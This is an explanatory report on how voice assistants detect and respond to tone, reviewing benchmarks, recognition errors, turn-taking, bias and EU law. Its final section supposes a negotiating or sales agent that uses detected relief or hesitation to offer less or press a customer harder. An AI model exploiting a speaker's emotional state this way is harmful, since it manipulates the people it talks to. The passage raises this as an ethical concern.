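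The gap is probably smaller than these numbers suggest, since marks out of 10 aren't percentages. The third test also covered age, accent and background sounds, which the models often got wrong even when asked about them directly. The judge must also have been strict, because the highest mark it gave any model for wording in single exchanges was 2.4, for GPT-4o Audio. In four-turn conversations, the marks for wording rose to between 4.4 and 4.9, but those for tone of voice fell from about 3 to about 1. Apparently the models followed the conversation better as it went on but didn't track the speaker's mood.

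A suitable reply also doesn't prove that the model detected the tone, since "My life is a mess" calls for comfort in almost any tone.

### One sentence, two deliveries

A better test uses minimal pairs, as StressTest does, but grades the reply. If a user says "yes" to sending £2,000 to their landlord, firmly in one recording and reluctantly in the other, the assistant should pay in the first case and check with the user in the second. An assistant that always pays or always checks gets only one of the two right.

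The test also needs a control in which the system receives only the transcript. If its replies are just as good without the audio, the voice didn't help. The test should also play each recording several times, because many models vary their replies between runs, so a difference between the replies to two recordings may be due to chance.

Early benchmarks only partly tested whether the reply changes with the tone. SD-Eval (2024) used speech that varied in emotion, accent, age and background sound, but graded only the text of the reply. StyleTalk, from the same year, introduced pairs in which the same words are spoken in different styles and call for different replies.

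*ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the full design. Its benchmark, ParaS2SBench, has 1,200 sentences, each synthesised in two deliveries that call for different replies. In one pair, a speaker says "The city is planning to build a new mall near my house", happily or angrily. A good reply to the happy version shares the excitement, while a good reply to the angry one asks what worries the speaker. In another pair, "It looks like you've outdone yourself with these answers!" is either sincere praise or a sarcastic complaint. Two further categories vary the speaker's age and gender rather than tone.

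A text model first rejected sentences whose words suggested one delivery more than the other, and sentences that would get much the same reply either way. Three people then checked the recordings. The benchmark also includes 1,490 unpaired lines, performed by actors, from two older collections of emotional dialogue.

The comparison included a cascade that used Whisper for transcription and a version that was given the correct words and tone, to show what a good score would look like. An automatic judge rated every reply from 1 to 5.

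| System | Emotion | Sarcasm | Actors' dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade, transcript only | 3.12 | 3.01 | 3.49 |
| Gemini | 3.81 | 3.26 | 3.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.65 | 2.94 | 3.61 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 3.63 | 2.96 | 3.64 |
| LLaMA-Omni 2 | 3.51 | 3.16 | 3.44 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 3.45 | 2.80 | 3.04 |
| Kimi-Audio | 2.67 | 2.67 | 1.27 |
| Freeze-Omni | 2.32 | 2.70 | 2.95 |
| Told the correct tone | 4.69 | 4.79 | 4.77 |

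A system that can't detect tone should average about 3 on the paired sentences, because it gives both recordings the same reply, which scores 5 for one delivery and 1 for the other. The cascade did better on the actors' dialogue, presumably because the words there reveal more of the emotion.

Yang and colleagues conclude that existing speech-to-speech models do no better than the cascade. For sarcasm that is nearly right. Gemini, the best of them, covered about 14% of the distance between the cascade and the version told the tone. For emotion it covered 44%, and five of the seven models beat the cascade. Some of that lead could come from better language models, though, since the cascade used a different backbone from the models it was compared with. (Billa's matched cascades avoid this problem.)

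Human ratings of how well the models handled emotion are inconsistent. In one part of the study, human raters gave replies from GPT-4o's voice mode, Qwen2.5-Omni and GLM-4-Voice average scores of 2.4 to 2.7 on the emotional sentences, about a point lower than the automatic judge did. In another part, listeners gave GPT-4o 3.8 and Qwen 4.0, compared with 3.0 for the cascade. The two sets of ratings are more consistent for sarcasm, where no existing model scored much above 3.

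A system that gives one perfect reply and one terrible one can also have the same average as a system that gives two noncommittal replies. "A new mall! How do you feel about that?" is a passable answer to both the happy and the angry speaker, and two passable answers could score more than 3 even if the model didn't detect the tone. Counting the pairs in which both replies were good would be more informative.

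### A reluctant "yes" to the bank

The largest recent test with human listeners comes from Hume AI, which sells both voice models and evaluations of other companies' models. Its announcement, *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (Hugging Face, 2026), gives the example of a bank's voice agent asking a customer whether they recognise a suspicious transaction. A confident "yes" and a hesitant one may mean different things.

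The speech-to-speech part of *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllón, Baird and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 systems. Ten were integrated speech models from Google, OpenAI and the makers of open models. The other five were pipelines from Deepgram, Inworld and ElevenLabs that process the speech before passing it to a language model. None was Hume's own, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Hume sells evaluations and so still benefits from a finding that ordinary tests miss important failures.

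The study used 50 scenarios and collected 48,053 ratings from people in Britain, Canada and the United States, who didn't know which system they were hearing. Averages are on a five-point scale.

| What listeners judged | Highest average | Also near the top |
|---|---|---|
| Response to an emotionally ambiguous message | Inworld with GPT-4o, 3.36 | GPT-Realtime-2, 3.34; Deepgram with GPT-4o, 3.28 |
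| Interpretation of a "yes" that sounds hesitant, afraid, angry or confused | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, 3.76 | GPT-Realtime-2, 3.74 |
| Usefulness to urgent, hostile or barely audible callers | Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, 4.02 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, 3.89; GPT-Realtime-2, 3.80 |
| Steering a hostile caller back to the problem | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, 3.77 | Deepgram with GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, 3.66 each |
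| Naturalness of the system's own voice | Deepgram with GPT-4o mini, 4.27 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, 4.19 |

In the first row, which is meant to reward attention to tone, pipelines built on a 2024 text model came first and third. They may have done well by being cautious. "Just to check, would you like me to go ahead?" is a good response to a reluctant caller. If nearly all the callers in these scenarios sound uneasy, a system could score well by checking every time, regardless of tone.

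The second row's score also includes a comparison between replies to the audio and replies to a transcript of the same words. The researchers ran this comparison on two small sets of scenarios, one naturalistic and one scripted.

| Effect of receiving audio | Naturalistic (9 scenarios) | Scripted (10 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rating | 4 systems | 10 systems |
| Lower rating | 10 systems | 5 systems |
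| No change | 1 system | none |

Nine of the 15 systems switched direction between the two sets. If the audio made no difference and ratings varied at random, we would expect about half to switch, so the results look a lot like chance.

The Deepgram systems are further evidence of this. They pass GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini a transcript in both conditions, so the language model never gets the tone. Yet all 15 systems, including these two, scored differently on the scripted set with audio than without it. Transcription errors could account for part of the difference, and the rest must be chance.

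Listeners probably aren't the main source of noise, because each reply in this part of the benchmark received about 49 ratings. But each system gave only one reply per scenario, and more ratings of that reply can't show what the system would have said on a second attempt.

GPT-Realtime-2 gained 0.17 points from the audio on both sets. The counts imply that at least one other system also did better with audio on both, though perhaps only slightly. Audio made almost no difference to the three Gemini systems' scores on either set. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live may therefore have come first in interpreting a doubtful "yes" because its replies are well worded, while making little use of the caller's voice. Ayllón and colleagues call their comparison descriptive and conclude that access to audio doesn't always help. Testing whether even GPT-Realtime-2's gain is real would require many more scenarios, with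 several replies to each.

### Other ways to vary the tone

In *S2S-Arena*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,243 spoken requests into four levels. At level 2, the model has to notice something about the voice. For example, a child who asks, "If it rains tomorrow, how should I plan my day?" should get suggestions suited to a child. At level 4, the model also has to match the speaker's tone in its reply, for instance by translating a cheerful message into Chinese in a cheerful voice.

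The researchers compared ten systems released between 2023 and 2025 in pairs and converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Every system starts at 1000, and a 400-point lead implies ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

| Level | What the request demands | Highest rating | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An ordinary answer | Qwen2.5-Omni, 1072 | SpeechGPT, 924 |
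| 2 | Noticing the voice | GPT-4o-realtime, 1199 | Mini-Omni, 803 |
| 3 | Speaking in a requested way | GPT-4o-realtime, 1242 | SpeechGPT, 722 |
| 4 | Noticing the voice and responding in kind | Doubao, 1206 | SpeechGPT, 794 |

Jiang and colleagues found that the gap between strong and weak systems grows as tone becomes more important. This may be partly an effect of the method. Only 5% of the recordings in the main comparison were at level 1. If the 1,001 comparisons followed the same proportions, each system had about ten comparisons at that level, and a win between equally rated systems raises the winner's rating by only 16 points. The level 1 ratings were therefore likely to stay close together even if the systems were very different.

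The requests don't come in matched pairs either, and a judge may prefer a reply for its content or its sound quality. Mini-Omni's backbone has half a billion parameters, so it could easily lose at level 2 for reasons unrelated to the child's voice.

*Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), from the data company Scale AI, uses real people speaking without a script. They acted out 452 multi-turn conversations while trying to make a model fail. Most of the 1,712 grading criteria concern other skills, such as coping when a speaker changes their mind mid-sentence, but some questions depend on something audible earlier in the conversation, such as the speaker's mood or a background noise. According to Siegel, who described the results for Scale, performance fell by 36.5% in relative terms when models had to remember these cues as well as the words.

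Scale also tested cascades on these questions, which amounts to a transcript-only control since they get only the text. They scored up to 36%, probably because the surrounding conversation often gives the answer away. If so, a speech-native model could also get much of its score from the words. Siegel takes the result to mean that better text reasoning can improve the understanding of audio, but that explanation is less likely because the cascades received no audio.

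The benchmarks use such different scales that their scores can't be compared with one another, only within a row.

| Benchmark | What varies in the speech | Judge | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaS2SBench | Emotion, sarcasm, age or gender, with the words held constant | Several models in sequence | Gemini, 3.55 of 5, among existing models (4.38 for a version of Kimi-Audio that the researchers trained for the task) | Kimi-Audio without that training, 2.35 |
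| WavBench, unprompted replies | Ten features of the voice and background | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o Audio, 2.78 of 10 | Step-Audio-2-mini, 2.55 |
| S2S-Arena, all levels | Voice, task and difficulty | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-Omni, 1246 | Mini-Omni, 676 |
| Audio MultiChallenge | Real conversations, some with vocal or background cues | o4-mini, reading text | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 54.7% | 25% or less |

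### Voices that are too easy to read

Synthetic speech lets benchmarks hold the words constant, but it also tends to leave out the difficult cases. Both WavBench and ParaS2SBench ran their synthetic emotional speech through a program called Emotion2Vec and discarded recordings in which it didn't detect the intended emotion clearly enough. This removes faulty recordings, but it also removes the faint reluctance people show when trying to be polite.

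Filtering can have a large effect on scores. Qwen3-Omni identified 93% of the emotions in WavBench, but only 29% in LISTEN's acted recordings with neutral wording. Filtering doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two tests also offered different sets of emotions and asked different questions. Still, a model that scores well on one collection may not do so on another.

Siegel reports that some models lost up to 21.5% of their performance when Scale replaced synthetic voices with recordings of people, who hesitate and correct themselves. The best Gemini models did slightly better with the real recordings. This comparison covers the whole benchmark, so it is a reason to distrust tests with synthetic voices in general, but it doesn't show that they exaggerate sensitivity to tone.

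Actors aren't a complete solution because they usually try to make a feeling obvious. In Hume's comparison, audio helped more systems on the scripted scenarios than on the naturalistic ones. Exaggerated delivery would produce that pattern, but the numbers are too small and noisy to be strong evidence.

### Judges that read instead of listen

Most of these benchmarks use a model to grade the replies, because human grading is slow and expensive. If that model infers emotion from words, it will have the same weakness the benchmark is meant to detect. For example, if a speaker angrily says "The city is planning to build a new mall near my house", the grader may classify the mall as good news and give a cheerful reply full marks.

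Yang and colleagues found that when they used OpenAI's gpt-audio as a judge, its explanations often relied on what the speaker said and ignored or invented details of how they said it. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.62.

The researchers got better results with a system that divides the work. One program transcribes the speech, others describe how it sounds, and a text model uses the transcript and descriptions to assign a score. To make the emotion and sarcasm detectors less likely to rely on the words, the researchers trained them on the same sentences spoken in different ways. The correlation with people's scores was 0.72 when the system had to detect the user's tone itself, and 0.78 when it received the correct label, as it does in the benchmark.

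The judge's scores still depend mainly on words. When the researchers left out the description of how the reply sounded, the correlation fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. The scores are therefore a fairly good measure of whether a reply says the right thing to an angry person, but a high score isn't strong evidence that the reply was spoken in the right tone.

Ayllón and colleagues studied the problem in speech synthesis. They asked seven audio models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT Audio 1.5, to rate synthetic voices and compared the ratings with those of human listeners. The average correlation for expressiveness was 0.47. It fell to 0.25 without the tests that contained a textual clue, such as an instruction to sound sad or a sentence with an obvious emotion.

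Part of the fall may also be due to how easy the recordings were to rate. The tests with clues tended to produce clear successes and failures, while people disagreed more about the ambiguous recordings. Even so, an average of 0.25 is too low for a judge meant to replace listeners. The study didn't examine judges of speech-to-speech conversations, and Hume used people to rate those conversations.

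Model judges may do better when comparing two recordings than when rating one. In another of Hume's tests, models had to label a clip from a list of 48 emotions, many of them close in meaning, and the best model was right only 22.7% of the time. When asked which of two clips expressed a given emotion more strongly, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 88.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

S2S-Arena compares replies, and its judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the same winner as people 82.9% of the time. That is encouraging, but people were choosing the better reply overall, so the judge could often have agreed with them based on the words alone. Agreement on pairs of replies with the same words but different voices would be better evidence that the judge takes the voice into account.

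Audio MultiChallenge doesn't have this problem because its judge, o4-mini, reads the replies instead of listening to them. Scale found that o4-mini agreed well with human graders. But without listening, the benchmark can check whether a model remembered that the user sounded upset but not whether it then answered in a kind voice. *Audio MultiChallenge* lists this as a key limitation.

### Whether people prefer the systems that score well

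*Mind the Gap!*, a study presented at the ACL conference in 2025, compared ordinary benchmarks with users' preferences between audio models. No single benchmark strongly predicted which models people preferred. Newer results are similar, though they aren't specific to tone.

Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* reports both preferences from live conversations and how often each system completed the user's task.

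| System | Preference (Elo) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning | 1046 | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high reasoning | 1014 | 71.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 1000 | 85.1% |
| GPT Realtime (August 2025) | 944 | 89.4% |
| ElevenLabs' default cascade | 937 | 90.5% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Sonic | 917 | 57.1% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high reasoning | 914 | 89.8% |

People liked Gemini best even though it failed about a quarter of the tasks. GPT-Realtime-2, which gained from hearing the caller on both of Hume's sets of scenarios, ranked below two older OpenAI models and was tied with a cascade, within the margin of error. So if GPT-Realtime-2 does respond better to tone, that isn't enough to make people prefer it. They may care more about speed or the sound of the assistant's voice, and most of their requests may not depend on tone.

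Scale AI's *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar contest inside people's own conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio led the speech-to-speech ranking, and Gemini 3 Pro and Flash led among models that reply in text. Gemini 3 Pro also leads Audio MultiChallenge, but the two benchmarks' results differ more for other models. Scale AI lists Voxtral Small at 26.3% on Audio MultiChallenge and GPT-4o Audio at 25.4%, practically a tie. In Voice Showdown, according to VentureBeat's *Scale AI launches Voice Showdown, the first real-world benchmark for voice AI* (2026), GPT-4o Audio is 94 points ahead, enough to win about 63% of direct comparisons.

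Preferences in these contests also depend on basics such as the language of the reply. Gosai and colleagues found that GPT-Realtime-1.5 often misunderstood short, noisy requests and answered in the wrong language. A user who gets such an answer is unlikely to notice whether it sounded sympathetic.

### Which systems respond to tone best

Of the systems tested, GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live show the strongest evidence of responding to tone. Listeners rated them almost equally at interpreting a doubtful "yes". The evidence is slightly stronger for GPT-Realtime-2 because its replies improved when it received the audio, but the improvement was small and was measured on 19 scenarios.

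Higher scores on other benchmarks are only weak evidence that a system responds to tone. Scale Labs reports 36.1% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and 34.7% for GPT-Realtime-1.5 on Audio MultiChallenge, too close to rank, and most of that benchmark tests memory and instruction-following. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that GPT-Realtime-2 scored 96.1% on a test of pauses, interruptions and turn-taking, and 39.8% on customer-service tasks, where Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 scored 52.1%. A system could do well on either of these last two tests without noticing that a caller was reluctant.

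Both leading models date from the first half of 2026, and none of these results covers GPT-Live or Gemini 3.8 Live. Those two models may well respond to tone better than their predecessors, but GPT-Live can pass harder requests to a text model, which could lose the tone. To test for this, a benchmark would have to include requests that are both difficult and dependent on tone, such as a hesitant "yes" in the middle of rearranging a mortgage.

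## How voice assistants fail on tone in use

A voice assistant can mishandle a reluctant "yes" before any language model interprets it. The speech recogniser may delete the "um" in front of it, or the assistant may send the money while the customer is pausing before saying "actually, no". Researchers have measured such failures mainly in the laboratory, by playing recordings to a system, so their figures show how a system can fail but not how often this happens to real customers.

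### Laughter, sadness and whispering

*ASR for Affective Speech* (2026) reports that recognisers make more mistakes on emotional speech than on neutral speech. The number of mistakes also depends on the emotion. Ayllón and colleagues tested 40 recognisers in the laboratory on 620 emotional clips from online videos, with human-checked transcripts. They measured the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken.

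The ten best recognisers all did worse on joyful or amused speech than on angry or frightened speech, by 3.3 to 5.1 percentage points. ElevenLabs Scribe, the most accurate overall, had a word error rate of 7.8% on joyful or amused speech and 4.2% on angry or frightened speech. On sad, bored or anxious speech, the ten had error rates of 7.7% to 11.8%. Ayllón and colleagues suggest that training recordings contain too little laughter and excitement. The clips also differed in their words and speakers, so emotion may not explain the whole gap.

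A cascade discards the tone of both angry and sad callers. It transcribes most of an angry caller's words correctly but makes more errors with a sad caller's, which leaves the language model less evidence of the sadness.

Some recognisers have much more trouble with whispering. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) used studio recordings of 107 people reading the same passage normally and in a whisper.

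| Recogniser | Error rate, normal | Error rate, whispered | Speakers with at least 20% errors when whispering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0 |
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | 1.3% | 2.1% | 0 |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.6 Pro | 1.2% | 8.1% | 17 |
| Whisper Large V3 | 1.5% | 11.5% | 20 |
| Zoom Scribe | 0.9% | 25.0% | 45 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 1.1% | 32.0% | 56 |
| Whisper with a speech detector in front | 1.0% | 42.9% | 67 |

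Most of the whispered errors in the lower rows were missing words, and the last row shows one cause. Many systems use a voice activity detector, a small program that decides which parts of the audio contain speech, and some discard the rest. The vocal folds don't vibrate in a whisper, so the detector can misclassify it as background noise. Qwen3-ASR's result had a similar cause. When Mansoor and colleagues relaxed the speech detection in their own installation, the share of whispered words the model missed fell from 32% to 6% on a smaller set of recordings.

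A transcript doesn't show where words are missing. On that smaller set, both AssemblyAI models cut off at least the last three words of 4 of the 16 whispered messages. A whispered "cancel the taxi, he's still in the house" could be transcribed as "cancel the taxi".

### Hesitations that the software deletes

Gemini's and ElevenLabs' recognisers write down every "um", repetition and false start by default, but each has a setting that removes them. Mansoor and colleagues compared both kinds of transcript with two reference texts for each recording, one containing the message the speaker meant to send and the other the words actually spoken. With the setting on, Gemini's error rate fell from 6.9% to 3.9% against the intended message and rose from 3.7% to 4.6% against the spoken words.

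A setting that removes filler words is useful to someone dictating an email but risky for someone answering a bank, because "yes… um, I mean… yes" may become "yes". Published accuracy figures can hide this loss of hesitation. A common scoring method removes filler words before comparing the text with the reference, so a recogniser that drops every "um" scores as well as one that keeps them.

A recogniser can also drop a speaker's correction even when it hasn't been asked to tidy the transcript. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, tested agents that negotiate freight prices with truckers. In one recording the trucker says, in Spanish, "eighteen thousand… no, eighteen thousand five hundred". Across two cascades, the transcript left out "five hundred" in 20 of 26 calls, and whenever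 an agent's reply showed that it had understood 18,000, those words were missing from its transcript. GPT-Live's transcript included them in all 13 calls. The test used one line from one speaker, so it shows that the error happens but gives little evidence of how common it is.

### Words that nobody said

Recognisers can also add words during a silence. The best-known evidence is a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, which is summarised in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026). They used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language impairment often caused by a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% (roughly one in 260 of all transcripts) were potentially harmful, for example because they described violence or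 implied a false authority.

Invented text was more common when the speaker paused for longer, as people with aphasia often do. The study was a test on archived recordings of real patients' speech, not a record of harm to them.

Zolkepli attributes the invented text to how Whisper works. The part that writes the transcript is itself a language model, guided by the sound. When the sound carries little information, it falls back on phrases common in its training data, such as "thank you for watching". Whisper can therefore turn a pause that a person would hear as doubt into a fluent sentence.

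Speech recognisers still write words when no one is speaking. In Zolkepli's tests, the large-v3 version of Whisper wrote words for 62% of 42 silent clips and 97% of 600 clips of music. Older and newer versions did the same to varying degrees. Published rates also depend on what researchers count. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier study in which large-v3 produced text for 40% of recordings without speech, while Zolkepli found that it produced something, if only a full stop, for every one. Recognisers from other developers also make this error. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for about 25% of recordings of only noise.

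A clip with no speech is an extreme case, so these percentages don't measure how often invented text appears during an ordinary pause. But they suggest that Koenecke and colleagues' finding wasn't limited to one old version of one program.

Retraining can help. Zolkepli's best version of Whisper, trained on both silence and recordings of stock phrases, wrote words for only 2.4% of the silent clips and also got better at transcribing those phrases when people really said them. An earlier model whose developers had added only non-speech audio wrote less because it missed real speech, producing nothing for 58% of clips of repeated speech. Voice activity detectors stop the recogniser from inventing text during silence, but as the whispering test showed, they can also remove a quiet speaker.

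### Pauses that sound like the end of a turn

An assistant has to decide when the user has finished speaking. It seems slow if it waits too long, but if it answers too soon, it interrupts people who are still thinking and may act on half a request.

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests voice assistants on recordings of 12 people making 100 requests with natural hesitations, such as asking for a flight to New York and then changing it to Boston. The assistants had to complete each request using simulated booking, banking and shopping tools.

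| System | Spoke before the user had finished | Completed requests with pauses | Completed requests with self-corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 13.5% | 55.6% | 58.8% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 14.1% | 44.4% | 47.1% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 19.2% | 50.0% | 35.3% |
| Grok | 25.5% | 33.3% | 29.4% |
| Cascade with GPT-4o | 33.0% | 44.4% | 17.6% |
| Ultravox | 47.9% | 33.3% | 35.3% |

Gemini Live 3.1 also gave no timely answer in 22 of the 100 scenarios, so its interruption rate makes it look slightly better than it is. Ultravox often interrupted with phrases like "let me check on that", which are annoying but harmless. In 42% of cases, Grok used a tool before the user had stopped speaking, which is potentially worse. This saves time when the tool only looks up flights, but a tool that sends money could complete the payment before a customer who says "yes… no, wait" has finished speaking.

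A newer system, described in *Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent* (2026), began speaking too early in 8.0% of turns, compared with 13.5% for GPT-Realtime.

Current systems look far more patient in another laboratory test. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a system stays silent when the user pauses before finishing their turn. GPT-Realtime-2.1 did so 99.8% of the time, Grok Voice 99.2%, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live 98.0% and Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime 89.3%.

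Better models can't be the main reason for the difference, because Gemini 3.1 Flash Live seems to be the same model that interrupted 19% of turns in the other test. Dong and colleagues checked for silence only during a particular interval, while Lin and colleagues counted any early start in a whole turn of hesitant speech, which gives a system more chances to fail. Their figure is probably closer to what a hesitant user would experience.

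The systems may also interrupt rarely partly because they are slow to respond. When a user had finished speaking, the same four gave a substantive answer within the required time in only 28% to 41% of cases. A system that always waits a little longer will rarely interrupt, even if it can't tell a pause for thought from a finished sentence. A person could also use the pitch before the pause to tell the two apart.

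### An "ok" that closed a deal

Listeners use backchannels, such as a murmured "mm-hmm" or "ok", to show that they are following. The same "ok" after a question is an answer. The difference lies in the timing and tone, so a transcript may not show it.

Popoca Moran and colleagues, most of whom work for the freight company Freight Technologies, compared three versions of the company's negotiating agent. Two were cascades, built with the frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit, and the third used GPT-Live. One of the researchers recorded the trucker's lines. In 15 calls per version, a program played a murmur or an interruption while the agent was talking.

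| | Pipecat | LiveKit | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped talking at a murmur | 26 of 28 | 21 of 22 | 20 of 29 |
| Stopped at a similar moment when nobody spoke | 0 of 28 | 0 of 22 | 13 of 29 |
| Treated the murmur as an answer on resuming | 10 of 26 | 5 of 21 | 1 of 19 |
| Registered a deal the trucker hadn't accepted | 5 of 12 deals | 7 of 13 | 1 of 10 |
| Did so right after an "ok" spoken over the agent | 3 | 2 | 0 |

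In one Pipecat call, the trucker had asked for 18,000 pesos. When the agent began, "Carlos, I can raise the offer to sixteen…", the program played "Ok". The agent stopped, registered a deal at 16,500 and hung up.

The mistake came from the conversation log, which contained the agent's whole planned message even though the trucker had heard only the beginning. The message ended by asking whether they had a deal, and the trucker's "Ok" came next in the log, so it looked like the answer to a question the agent hadn't yet asked aloud. The language model, gpt-4.1-mini, is small and dated, but a better one could easily make the same mistake from this log.

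The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't test them for significance. If the five deals that followed an "ok" had fallen at random among the 45 calls, GPT-Live would have had none of them about 12% of the time. The evidence is somewhat stronger for all 13 deals without acceptance, because GPT-Live would have had one or none of those by chance only about 2% of the time. Both cascades also ran with default settings, which a careful developer would change.

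Other tests suggest that speech-native models usually cope with a simple murmur. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) reports that Gemini Live 2.0 carried on with its answer after 93% of murmurs and GPT-4o Realtime after 70%, though both models are now old. Dong and colleagues found that the ten models they tested this way kept talking, on average, about 85% to 90% of the time when they should have. But some interjections, such as "mm-hmm, I know" or a puzzled "mm-hmm?", called for a shorter or simpler explanation. When the models rightly kept talking after these, they shortened their answer only 4.5% of the time and simplified it only 5.7% of the time.

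### Reluctance, sarcasm and distress

An assistant can recognize every word and respond without interrupting, yet miss what the speaker means. The evidence for this also comes from laboratory tests, with examples such as Mangla's calls from sobbing customers, the sarcastic praise in ParaS2S and Hume's "yes" said in a doubtful tone.

A voice assistant that misjudges when a speaker has finished can also misjudge what they meant. Suppose a bank's assistant asks whether to send £2,000, and the customer says "yes" and then, after a second, "I suppose so". In the freight test, Pipecat's voice activity detector needed only 0.2 seconds of silence before a second program judged whether the turn was over. If a system decides at that point that the customer has finished, the language model gets only the "yes", without the words that expressed doubt.

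Companies may struggle to discover such errors. In the freight call, anyone reading the log would have concluded that Carlos had agreed to the price. Unless a company listens to its recordings, it depends on complaints, which omit customers who never noticed the error or who blamed themselves.

### When an unusual voice sounds like a mood

A system that responds to tone can misjudge people whose ordinary voices differ from those in its training data. Parkinson's disease often makes speech quieter and flatter, which can sound bored or sad. Some autistic people speak with unusually flat or unusually varied pitch. A stammer or aphasia adds pauses that don't indicate doubt.

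Earlier experiments give reason to expect such errors. Qwen3-Omni rated slow speech as more sarcastic, and Chen, Wei and colleagues could make models label sincere clips as sarcastic by raising the pitch and lengthening the pauses. If someone always speaks slowly, or in a high voice with long pauses, a model might label every sentence they say as sarcastic. German and Chinese listeners interpreted intentions partly by the habits of their own language, and a model trained mostly on one language could do the same. None of these experiments compared disabled speakers with others, so it is still an inference that these effects harm particular groups.

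Ayllón and colleagues measured how word recognition differs between groups of speakers, using 230 clips covering 23 accents of English. The gap in word error rate between native and non-native speakers ranged from 2.2 percentage points for ElevenLabs Scribe to 8.0 for AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro. The ten best recognisers had error rates of 4.4% to 7.0% for native speakers and 6.6% to 13.0% for speakers from places where English is a common second language, such as India, Nigeria and the Philippines.

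These figures are relevant to judging mood because many systems rely heavily on the words to do it. If a recogniser gets more of a speaker's words wrong, the model has less evidence to correct a mistaken impression of the voice. The figures don't show that a system would mistake a Nigerian accent for anger.

An average accuracy figure can hide a higher error rate for a minority of callers. Suppose 20 callers in 1,000 are distressed, and a detector correctly flags 16 of them but also flags 5% of the calm callers. It raises 65 alarms, 49 of them false. Now suppose it flags 15% of the calm callers in a group with naturally flat voices, and the other rates stay the same. For every 1,000 callers in that group, it raises 163 alarms, 147 of them false. A developer would have to report the false-alarm rate for each group to reveal this difference.

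### What the law allows

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats inferring emotion from a voice as a risk in itself. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, which includes the voice, at work and in education. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble cites the scientific concern that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person doesn't always express them the same way.

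The Act makes an exception for medical and safety reasons. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines interpret this exception narrowly. A system that monitors employees for burnout, for instance, doesn't qualify.

The ban protects employees and students but not customers. Under the guidelines, a call centre may use software to detect anger in callers' voices but not in the voices of its own staff. It must tell callers when it does this. The Act also classes emotion recognition outside the banned settings as high-risk, which brings duties including documentation and human oversight. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties.

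The Act's definition depends on biometric data, and the guidelines exclude analysis of written text from it. An employer's cascade that guesses a worker's mood from a transcript may therefore be legal where a speech-native model that draws the same conclusion from the recording is not, even though the transcript is weaker evidence of mood.

Second, an assistant can get much of what it needs from prosody without judging the speaker's feelings, such as noticing that the speaker stressed *Ana* or that "Cancel it?" was a question. The Act's preamble also says that detecting an obvious feature such as a raised voice or a whisper isn't emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. The boundary is still unclear, because the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system mentions "intentions" as well as emotions, and a hesitant "yes" could be evidence of either.

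Privacy law adds further limits. In the EU, a recording of an identifiable person is personal data, and an inference about their health gets stronger protection. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint, which identifies a speaker, but inferring a mood doesn't necessarily require one. A recording reveals more than a transcript even if nobody analyses the speaker's mood. In Ayllón and colleagues' tests, the best specialised program correctly classified whether two clips came from the same speaker 89.5% of the time. A company that keeps audio to check for misunderstood tone is therefore also keeping data that could be used to recognise its customers.

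### Whether products should respond to mood

The case for such products is clearest for callers who can't or won't put their distress into words. Mangla's caller, who sobs as he offers his last forty dollars, needs a hardship review but doesn't ask for one and may not know it exists. An assistant that ignores his voice and takes the money is still making a decision, so it isn't neutral.

One objection is that the system will often be wrong, and more often for some people than for others. The harm depends on what the system does next. If it mistakes a flat voice for sadness and asks "Are you happy to go ahead?", the user loses a few seconds. If it refuses a payment or marks the user as hostile, they may have to prove they were calm, which is hard.

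Even a system that always reads tone correctly could use it against the speaker. The freight agent negotiates for the shipper, against the person it is talking to. If it could hear that Carlos sounded relieved at 16,500 pesos, it could offer him less next time. A sales agent that detects hesitation can stop and explain, or it can press harder when the customer is weakest. Better tone detection makes both easier, and accuracy tests don't show which one a company has chosen.

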